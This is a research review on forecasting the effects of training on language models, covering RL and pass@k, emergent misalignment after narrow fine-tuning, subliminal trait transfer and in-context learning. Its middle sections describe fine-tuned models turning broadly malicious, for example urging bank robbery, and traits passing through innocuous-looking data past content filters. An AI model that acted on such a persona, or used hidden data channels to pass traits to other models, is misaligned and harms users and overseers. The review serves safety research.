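Suppose a base model, which has had pretraining but no further training, solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts (its pass@1). The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 18 per cent in 10 attempts (pass@10) and about 87 per cent in 100 (pass@100). If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 90 per cent, anyone who sees only one answer from the model before and after training will think it has gained an ability, although training may only have made it solve the problem more often.

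Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@100. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems in 2 per cent of attempts, and the trained model solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts but never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 2 to 45 per cent, but average pass@100 falls from 87 to 50 per cent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

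With enough attempts, a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning in each model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where guesswork almost never passes all the tests. They also found that the base model was quite likely to write the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

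If Yue and colleagues are right, the base model's pass@256, which can be measured before training, is a rough ceiling on what reinforcement learning can achieve. But we can infer little from it about how far a particular run will get. With each of the six algorithms they tried, pass@1 after training was still more than 40 points below the ceiling.

### Can training go beyond the base model?

One reply was that the training had been too short. Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. The question is hard to settle with ordinary language models because nobody knows exactly what their pretraining data contained. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) by creating all the pretraining data themselves.

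Researchers trained a small transformer to rewrite strings of letters according to fixed rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the right single letter within 256 tokens. At the two hardest levels, applying one rule at a time takes more tokens than this limit allows. The base model solved none of the 32 test problems at these levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

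During reinforcement learning, the model learned shortcuts by merging rules. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model can turn "bae" into "a" in one step. The pretraining data contained only steps that applied a single rule. The reward did not require intermediate steps to be valid, but most of the shortcuts the model learned were. When Abdulsalam and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts, it learned many more invalid shortcuts because it also imitated any bad steps in those attempts. GRPO discourages steps that are more common in failures than in successes.

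They found something similar in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logical circuits. Of 160 circuits too long to simplify one gate at a time, the trained model solved 57 within 16 attempts, while the original model rarely solved any in 1,024.

The token limit makes these results a little less dramatic, because the starting models might have solved many of the problems step by step with a higher limit. The dispute is also partly about what counts as new, since a merged rule is absent from the pretraining data but all the rules it combines are present.

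In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) observed no new strategies after reinforcement learning. They first taught copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B to do modular arithmetic with symbols in place of numbers. Some copies learned only to work forwards through a problem, some only to work backwards, and some to do either, choosing at random. All scored about 80 per cent on short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward copies levelled off at about 60 per cent and the backward copies at about 50. The copies that knew both strategies reached at least 95 per cent, mainly by learning which strategy suited which problem. This difference could not have been predicted from the scores before reinforcement learning, but reading a few of the solutions would have shown which copies used both strategies.

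Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They pretrained small models on word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as in the study by Yue and colleagues. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points if the training problems were slightly beyond the pretraining range, where the base model still succeeded occasionally. The gains vanished when the training problems were too easy or far too hard. An answer counted only if the working was also correct, so lucky guesses can't explain the gains.

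On this account, Yue and colleagues saw no expansion because they tested mathematics and programming, which ordinary pretraining already covers heavily. The pretraining data must also include some examples from the setting in which a problem appears. Reinforcement learning did not carry the skill over to a setting that made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, but it did when the share was 1 per cent.

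The order of steps in pretraining can also affect the outcome, not just how often a skill appears. In the letter puzzles, shortcuts emerged when the steps that shorten a string had often followed one another in pretraining. When Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a model on about the same share of these steps, but with fewer of them in a row, it developed far fewer shortcuts.

The order of training stages may matter too. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a base checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Training order can't fully explain the dispute, since Yue and colleagues also started from base models in their mathematics experiments. The base models in those experiments often needed more than 32 attempts to catch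 up with the models trained by reinforcement learning, so a test that stops at 32 could miss them catching up.

### Ingredients inside the base model

Pass@k shows whether a base model can produce a solution, but not what inside the model makes this possible. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried, without changing any weights, to make base models perform like reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

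1. They used a sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's working into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result.
2. For each kind, they fitted a direction that pushes the base model towards writing such sentences when they add it to the base model's activity. This technique is called steering.
3. They let the base model solve problems. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activity determined which direction to add.

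In a pair of base and reasoning models with 32 billion weights each, steering raised the base model's accuracy on school mathematics from 69.5 to 95.5 per cent, close to the reasoning model's 97.2. Across four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning and three benchmarks, steering closed on average about 76 per cent of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models, although it affected only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. In two of these pairs, adding the direction for a random kind of sentence closed 20 to 28 per cent of the gap.

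The method closed much less of the gap, only 11 per cent, for four reasoning models trained by distillation, in which a model learns by imitating a stronger model's solutions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. Yue and colleagues had likewise found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, raised pass@k well above the base model's, even at large k.

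Someone with only the base model could not have used any of this as a forecast, because they would not have known what to look for. Venhoff and colleagues took the kinds of sentence and the timing from the finished reasoning model, and they fitted the directions to its output.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They gave a reasoning model's written reasoning to its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the base model's activations shortly before each point where the reasoning model had backtracked. They then subtracted the average activations over all of the reasoning to get a direction in activation space.

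Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activity made it write words such as "wait" much more often, but adding it to the base model had no such effect. A direction computed from the reasoning model's own activity was similar (cosine 0.74) and did not make the base model backtrack either. So the base model already represented something relevant to backtracking, but only the reasoning model used it to backtrack. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing circuits.

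The direction is only part of the mechanism, since it was often active when the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. The reasoning model learned by distillation, so the result doesn't directly show what reinforcement learning does. This model was one of the distilled models for which Venhoff and colleagues closed almost none of the gap, as one would expect if steering can't make its base model backtrack.

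Ward and colleagues also needed text generated by the finished model to find the direction. Before training, nothing would have suggested that this direction, among the very many in the base model's activity, would later trigger backtracking.

Other internal evidence is mixed on whether training adds anything new. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changes models almost linearly, and interprets this as amplifying solutions that already dominate early in training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes 13 features that had no detectable link with reasoning at the first few checkpoints but a clear link by the end, and treats them as evidence that training builds some behaviours from scratch. Both findings could be true, since a mostly linear change leaves room for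 a few new features. But researchers could identify the 13 features only after training. Linear change would be more useful for forecasting, because researchers could extrapolate from the first part of a run, although this would require a pilot run.

### Signs that are visible before training

The best evidence for an early sign comes from reading what base models write. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two models with 3 billion weights each, Qwen and Llama, on Countdown, the number puzzle mentioned earlier. For example, the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to reach a target of 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after the same training Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama about 30.

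Gandhi and colleagues counted four habits in the models' working: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that contained the habits. Llama then improved as much as Qwen with reinforcement learning. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well, as long as they contained the habits. When the examples had placeholder text instead of reasoning, Llama scored only about 30 to 35 per cent.

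They also tried a more general method, continuing Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages rewritten as questions with reasoning and answers. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen if those pages were rich in the four habits, but improved only a little if they contained few of them.

This comes closer to a forecast than the work on internals does. Researchers can count the habits before reinforcement learning, and the experiments tested a prediction about what adding them would do. However, Gandhi and colleagues proposed the habits as an explanation after seeing that Qwen had improved more. They also counted the habits in a Llama model with 70 billion weights and found little backtracking, but they trained only the two small models. A successful prediction for a third model would have been much stronger evidence.

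The count also doesn't show which habits will last. After Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two. The structure of the puzzles may help predict the order of learning. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models learn balanced Countdown solutions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones such as a − (b × (c + d)).

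Pass@k is a simpler predictor. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally also had a higher pass@k afterwards. This is partly trivial, because a model that starts ahead can finish ahead without improving more than the others. Kang and colleagues (2025), as summarised in Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), found that models with better scores after fine-tuning sometimes ended up worse after reinforcement learning. Pass@k at large k predicted the final result much better than those scores did.

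One could also test a model on the component skills of a task to predict whether reinforcement learning will help. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates complex abilities by making their steps more reliable. For example, if each step of a ten-step solution succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the whole solution succeeds only 0.6 per cent of the time. Raising the success rate of each step to 95 per cent raises that of the whole solution to 60 per cent. One might therefore expect any model that has mastered every component to benefit from reinforcement learning.

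The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning can teach models to combine separate skills. According to Qu's summary, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that it could teach models to combine two functions they had learned separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately nearly always failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

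Qu tested component skills as a forecast, using two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping round after 9. Applying them in that order to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Qu fine-tuned small models on different mixtures of single and combined operations, tested them, and then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on combined problems:

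| Model and fine-tuning | Accuracy on moving / adding alone | Combined problems, pass@64 before | Combined problems, pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, both operations | 100% / 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, both operations and 100 combined examples | 100% / 100% | 18% | 45% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, moving only and 300 combined examples | 97% / 0% | 3% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-1B, both operations | 100% / 100% | 0% | 48% |

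For Qwen, pass@64 was a better guide than the component tests, which were misleading in both directions. In the first row, Qwen had mastered both operations but learned nothing, because it never produced a full solution that could earn a reward. In the third row, it failed every test of addition on its own, but it sometimes added correctly within a longer solution, and reinforcement learning built on those successes.

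Pass@64 was also wrong for Gemma. It was zero on the 150 test problems, but Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to start from. If a model can solve 0.3 per cent of problems at this rate, a test of 150 problems will include none of them about 64 per cent of the time. Gemma solved the six problems before reinforcement learning, so Qu could have used them to see that the zero was unreliable, but found them only afterwards, when looking for an explanation.

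## Changes of character after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves in areas that the new data don't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

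In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and added controls. They had GPT-4o write thousands of questions on each of eight other subjects, such as health and car maintenance, with both correct and incorrect answers. Models fine-tuned on the incorrect answers became broadly misaligned, which here means they expressed a wish to harm or control people or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. For example, when a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions did not become misaligned. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but for code it appeared only when three quarters of the examples were bad.

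Rates of misalignment vary widely between studies. Turner and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Wang and colleagues, found that a model with 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time and still write coherently. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90 per cent of performance on the target task.

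Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual misalignment rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds. It also found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. A forecast therefore has to specify which misbehaviour it is about and how to measure it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect was also highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

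### A character the model already knew

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the model's activity on pretraining text. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad data. They added each one to the original model's activity to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted the strongest candidates from the misaligned models' activity to see whether the misalignment went away.

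The most effective feature, named the "toxic persona", is most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Among the models examined, the increase in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

One proposed explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including nasty ones. Gradient descent strengthens a nasty character because doing so makes the bad advice in the fine-tuning data more probable, but this also makes the character's other behaviors more probable. Reinforcement learning that rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers also produced broad misalignment. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, which suggests that the training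 drew on something the model already had.

Evidence from other models supports this. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed the average difference in activity between a model's misaligned and aligned answers. Removing this one direction made many separately fine-tuned models more aligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced which attention heads contribute to such directions, and three of the five highest-ranked head locations were the same in every fine-tuned model.

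*BLOCK-EM* (2026) tested whether emergent misalignment depends on these features by discouraging the model from strengthening a fixed set of them during fine-tuning. This reduced the misalignment by up to 95 per cent across six subjects, without harming performance on the target task. When fine-tuning continued long enough, the misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers. One can therefore predict fairly well which features will produce the change in a short run, but less well in a long one.

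The toxic persona feature can also give a warning when behavioural tests do not. When only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, the feature was already clearly more active, while the misalignment score was still zero. However, the feature was measured after fine-tuning, so someone has to train a model on the milder dataset before getting a warning that a dataset with more bad examples might cause misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* found that the drift in a model's representations rose and fell during training whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, so a general measure of internal change may not work as a warning.

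### Why the narrow lesson is harder to learn

A model trained on bad financial advice could fit that data equally well by giving such advice and otherwise behaving as before. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared this narrow solution with the general one, in which the model becomes broadly misaligned, and found the general one more stable and much easier to reach. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite this result and test whether changing the learning-rate schedule can avoid the general solution. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice with various schedules, but found no run that was clearly better aligned than another with the same or higher training loss.

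The idea resembles circuit efficiency in modular addition, where training favours the solution that gets the same result with smaller weights. It gives a reason to expect broad changes by default. But comparing the two solutions for a new dataset requires training both, so the idea doesn't yet predict how large the change will be.

### Trait directions exist long before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning strengthens a character already represented in the model, the direction for that character should be measurable before fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for such directions in 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. To get the direction for "evil", they had the model continue descriptions of a cruel character and of a harmless one, then subtracted the average activity for the harmless character from the average for the cruel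 one.

Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Some traits took longer, and humour had barely emerged by the end. Adding the early directions to the activity of the finished chat model still made it express the traits more strongly. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, far above the value of nearly zero expected for random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. But this is low enough that a developer would do better to recompute the direction just before fine-tuning.

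Predicting whether a model will become evil requires estimating how far a particular dataset will push it along an "evil" direction, as well as finding that direction in the base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a way to screen data by measuring how far the activations for a training example differ from the base model's along the trait direction. Examples with a large difference are likely to shift the trait, and some of them get past ordinary content filters.

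Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which questions would get bad answers after fine-tuning. They measured the original model's activity on each question along 150 random directions, then fitted a linear model to predict the fine-tuned model's alignment scores from these measurements. On questions left out of the fit, the linear model explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores. Fitting it required scores from the fine-tuned model, so it could not have been used to predict, before fine-tuning, that the original model would become misaligned.

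### Forecasts from reading the data

The most direct test of forecasting before training, *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), uses no information about the model's internals. It assembles over 5,000 questions of the form "will fine-tuning this model on this dataset clearly increase this kind of misbehaviour?", covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. It reserves the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test, so the forecaster has to predict how a stronger model would respond to new data.

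Their forecaster combines four numbers in a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability:

- how often this kind of misbehaviour emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how coherently the dataset pushes towards it, as judged by a language model that reads a sample of the data
- the highest such score for any of the 16 kinds of misbehaviour
- how often the target model already chooses the bad answer on a multiple-choice test

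Given one case where misbehaviour emerged and one where it did not, the forecaster assigns the first a higher probability 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Leading language models given only a description of the case and 100 training examples scored 48 to 65 per cent, and models asked to forecast their own behaviour scored 45 per cent. Misbehaviour emerged in about 22 per cent of the test cases, so always forecasting 22 per cent would give an average squared error of about 0.17. The forecaster's error was 0.134, a useful but not huge improvement.

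The regression relies almost entirely on the third number, so its predictions in effect depend on whether the data push coherently towards any kind of misbehaviour. The fourth number, the only one that comes from testing the target model, ranked cases worse than chance when used alone. In this benchmark, differences between datasets mattered more than differences between models, perhaps partly because many of the datasets were designed to be either flawed or harmless.

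Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does in open conversation. When they used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice tests, but a longer behavioural audit showed no clear benefit.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Researchers can't predict a change of character by reading the fine-tuning data if the cause isn't visible there. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's seemingly unrelated output. For instance, a teacher that prefers owls might generate lists of numbers. A student built from the same base model and fine-tuned on these lists also comes to prefer owls, even if the researchers have removed every explicit reference to animals.

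A short calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher then takes one small training step Δ that strengthens the trait. The student learns to match the teacher's output on some unrelated input. If g is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights, then to a first approximation:

teacher's output − student's output ≈ g · Δ

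student's step ≈ learning rate × (g · Δ) × g

student's step · Δ ≈ learning rate × (g · Δ)²

A square is never negative, so the student's step can't point away from the teacher's. For example, suppose Δ is (0.1, 0), so that only the teacher's first weight has gone up, and g is (0.5, 2). The teacher's output then rises by 0.05, and with a learning rate of 1 the student's step is (0.025, 0.1). If g were (−0.5, 2), the teacher's output would fall by 0.05, and the student's step would be (0.025, −0.1). The student's first weight goes up in both cases. If the student started from different weights than the teacher, it would have a different gradient, and its step could point toward or away from the teacher's.

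The argument in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require the input to mean anything. The paper explains why random noise can even carry a trait better than real data. Noise affects the network's internal activity in many directions at once, so it is more likely to affect the directions that matter for the trait.

The calculation covers one step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied a small digit classifier over a whole training run. A teacher model learned to recognise digits using ten outputs, and had three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher learned to match only the spare outputs, on images of pure noise. It then recognised 55 per cent of real digits.

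At each training step, the researchers compared the gradient for matching the spare outputs with the gradient for recognising digits. The two were slightly aligned at 78 per cent of steps, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075. When the researchers removed the shared part from the student's update at those steps, the student still learned to match the spare outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent, about what guessing would give.

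In principle, someone with the starting weights could forecast a hidden trait by computing the dot product of the two gradients, as in the first section. But they would have to suspect the trait already, and they could easily miss such a weak agreement in a small sample. A first gradient that looks harmless also doesn't prove that training is safe. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the curvature of the loss can bend training towards weights that matter for alignment, even if the first step hardly affects them.

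### Shared starting weights help but are not essential

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used number lists to pass preferences for animals between small Pythia models, and counted the students whose preference became stronger than that of every comparison student trained on neutral lists. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of students met this test, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When starting weights and data order differed, 19 per cent met it, and their median gain was 0.8 points. The one-step argument therefore explains the strongest cases but not all of them.

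It is also unclear how well hidden the signal is. Earlier studies had found that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text mostly destroyed it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by treating the teacher as essentially a random network, so that training on slightly changed data no longer produces the same trait. But when Tang and colleagues drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies as the teacher's, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer survived in Pythia, and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. A person could easily inspect these frequencies but would see nothing in them to suggest a fondness for elephants.

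In the same study, Tang and colleagues predicted how much of a trait would transfer between teachers and students taken from 13 checkpoints of one pretraining run. They modelled each transfer as a teacher factor multiplied by a student factor, with a correction for how close together the checkpoints were. This explained 90 to 97 per cent of the variation in pairs left out of the fit. One could therefore test a checkpoint with a few partners and predict how much would transfer with the others, without knowing what is happening inside the models.

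Traits can also shift when the data contain no hidden preference. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the more probable an animal was as the model's favourite before fine-tuning, the more that probability fluctuated during training on neutral data, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. This is partly expected, because a probability near zero has no room to fall. The correlation also doesn't indicate whether the preference will strengthen or weaken.

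### Letting the untrained model process the data

Although a person can't read such a trait in a list of numbers, the model that will train on the list may react to it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, ran the untrained model on the data and averaged its activity at the last token of each example. They then added this average, multiplied by a scaling factor, to the model's activity while it answered questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" Its answers were the forecast. For four datasets that looked harmless to human and AI reviewers, the results with Qwen3-14B were:

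| Preference for | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third has the right direction but is far too small, and the fourth is completely wrong. Keyword searches and GPT-4o's review of the data detected nothing in any of the four cases. But the researchers tried a range of scaling factors and reported the best result, so hindsight may have improved even the good forecasts.

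Fine-tuning on insecure code raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.8 to 45.4 per cent, against a forecast of 44.9. Secure code, which should have been a harmless control, raised it to 47.9 per cent, against a forecast of 45.1. The method correctly predicted that both datasets would make this model less safe, which would be hard to guess from reading the secure code. It was less accurate at comparing datasets. Of the four tested for safety, it ranked the two code datasets as the least harmful, but they were the most harmful.

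### Forecasting dispositions from the training history

Developmental cognitive interpretability, an approach proposed in 2026, tries to predict a model's goals and preferences from how it was trained, without examining its weights or activity. It assumes that a few quantities, such as how much an agent values each kind of object, can summarise its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. If those quantities change in a regular way during training, researchers can learn the pattern from some agents and use it to predict the behaviour of others.

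Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on 298 agents that learned to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some trained on one goal, such as a red diamond, and others on two goals in succession. Each agent then faced mazes with two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one it reached first. With 24 possible objects there are 276 pairs. They gave each object a score, so that

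probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

For each agent, 24 scores could therefore summarise 276 choice probabilities. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequently chosen object in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences even among objects they had never trained on.

To predict the scores from the training history, Brown and Young gave each colour and shape a value and added the two to get an object's score. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until its score reaches a target. Suppose all values start at zero, all features are equally easy to learn, and the target is 4. Training on a red diamond then gives red and diamond a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a red cross, its score starts at 2 because of red, so training raises red only to 3 and cross only to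 1. Given a black diamond and a black cross, the agent should then choose the diamond in about 73 per cent of the cases where it reaches either one, even though it was last trained on a cross.

The real agents showed both effects in this example. Old values persisted through the second stage, and a feature that the agent already valued slowed the learning of a new one. The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others (shape usually mattered more than colour) and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It has ten changing values for each agent and 57 fixed numbers that all the agents share, while the agents' networks have 4.8 million weights.

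The model was fitted only to agents with one stage of training, yet it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. It did better than every alternative Brown and Young tried, including one that used only the last stage. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so the experiment gives less evidence about the effect of order than the example might suggest. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, and did not compare their forecasts with any based on the agents' internals.

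Nobody has yet shown that the approach works for language models. In a maze, the relevant features are just colours and shapes, and the researchers know exactly what each stage rewards. It is much harder to say in advance which features of a conversation a language model will come to value. Chen and colleagues' forecaster does predict language models' dispositions from training data, but they tested it only on fine-tuning with fixed examples, and it doesn't model how one stage of training affects the next.

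Successive training stages can affect the same trait in a language model quite differently. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how strongly their trait directions could influence OLMo-3's answers after each post-training stage. After fine-tuning on example answers, the direction for impoliteness had less effect, but the ones for evil and flattery had more. The researchers think this rise probably occurred because directions are easier to extract from a model that follows instructions, rather than because of a real change. The effect of those two directions fell only in the next stage, when the model learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning then reduced it only slightly further. A forecast based only on the first stage would have missed most of the reduction.

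## Learning during use, in the prompt and in the weights

Models can also learn while people use them. A language model can pick up a task from a few worked examples in a prompt, although its weights stay the same. The rule it learns by must already be in the weights, so someone who fully understood them could in principle work out what any prompt would teach the model. But it is very easy to give the model the prompt and see what happens, so understanding is useful mainly for prompts that nobody has tried.

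### A learning rule inside fixed weights

Researchers have found such a rule in small networks trained on linear regression. In this task, the prompt lists N pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, all produced by the same hidden linear rule, and then a new input x. The network has to give the matching y. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, compared this with training a linear model y = w·x on the pairs. If w starts at zero and the learning rate is η, one step of gradient descent gives

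w = (η/N) × (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + …)

prediction for x = (η/N) × [y₁(x₁·x) + y₂(x₂·x) + …]

An attention head can compute the second line directly, with x as its query, the xᵢ as its keys and the yᵢ as its values. The match is exact for linear attention, which leaves out the step that makes the attention weights add up to 1. The transformer never computes w, and none of its own weights change.

For example, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input 3 and η = 0.2, the head outputs 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3, while the right answer is 6. A second layer can take another step using what is left of the targets, 1 and 2. This adds 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5 and brings the prediction to 4.5.

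When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression tasks, its weights matched this construction after rescaling. The match predicts how the network fails on unfamiliar prompts. If the inputs are larger than in training, the learning rate built into the weights is too high, and the error rises steeply, as it does for gradient descent. The construction also shows that no prompt can teach this layer certain things. For example, with the pairs (−1, 1) and (1, 1) from the rule y = x², the two products cancel and the layer predicts zero for every input. Neurons placed before the attention layer let a network learn curves, but only by reweighting features those neurons already compute, much like the lazy networks discussed earlier.

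The match is less simple in deeper networks. Trained networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent and behaved more like a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. With standard attention the match was worse. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, found that a 16-layer transformer came much closer to the exact best-fitting line than to one step of gradient descent. With noisy data, large networks approached Bayesian averaging, which weighs the examples against what was likely beforehand. With one input, this gives

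w = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / (x₁² + x₂² + … + λ)

where λ is larger for noisier data. For the two pairs above, w is 10/5 = 2 if λ = 0 and 10/6 ≈ 1.67 if λ = 1.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss, rather than gradient descent. The two algorithms reach nearly the same answer if they run for long enough, so the final output can't show which one a network uses. All these networks were trained only on regression, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their gradient-descent account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

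### Which rule will a network learn?

A network's in-context learning rule can change with further training, as when induction heads form or their effect fades. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) predicts such changes without looking at the weights. In one of its three tasks, a transformer is given the colours of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next one. The training data come from D urns, each with its own mixture of colours. The network can memorise the D mixtures and identify which urn the balls came from, or it can estimate the mixture from the balls drawn so far. Only the second strategy works for a new urn.

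Wurgaft and colleagues treat the network's prediction as a blend of the two strategies, in which memorising has weight p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = γ × N^(1−α) × (loss advantage of memorising) − (extra complexity of memorising)

Early in training, when the number of training steps N is small, the complexity term dominates, so the network generalises. The loss advantage counts for more as N grows, and the network may eventually memorise. To estimate complexity, the researchers ran file compressors on the code and data that each strategy needs, then raised the compressed sizes to a power β.

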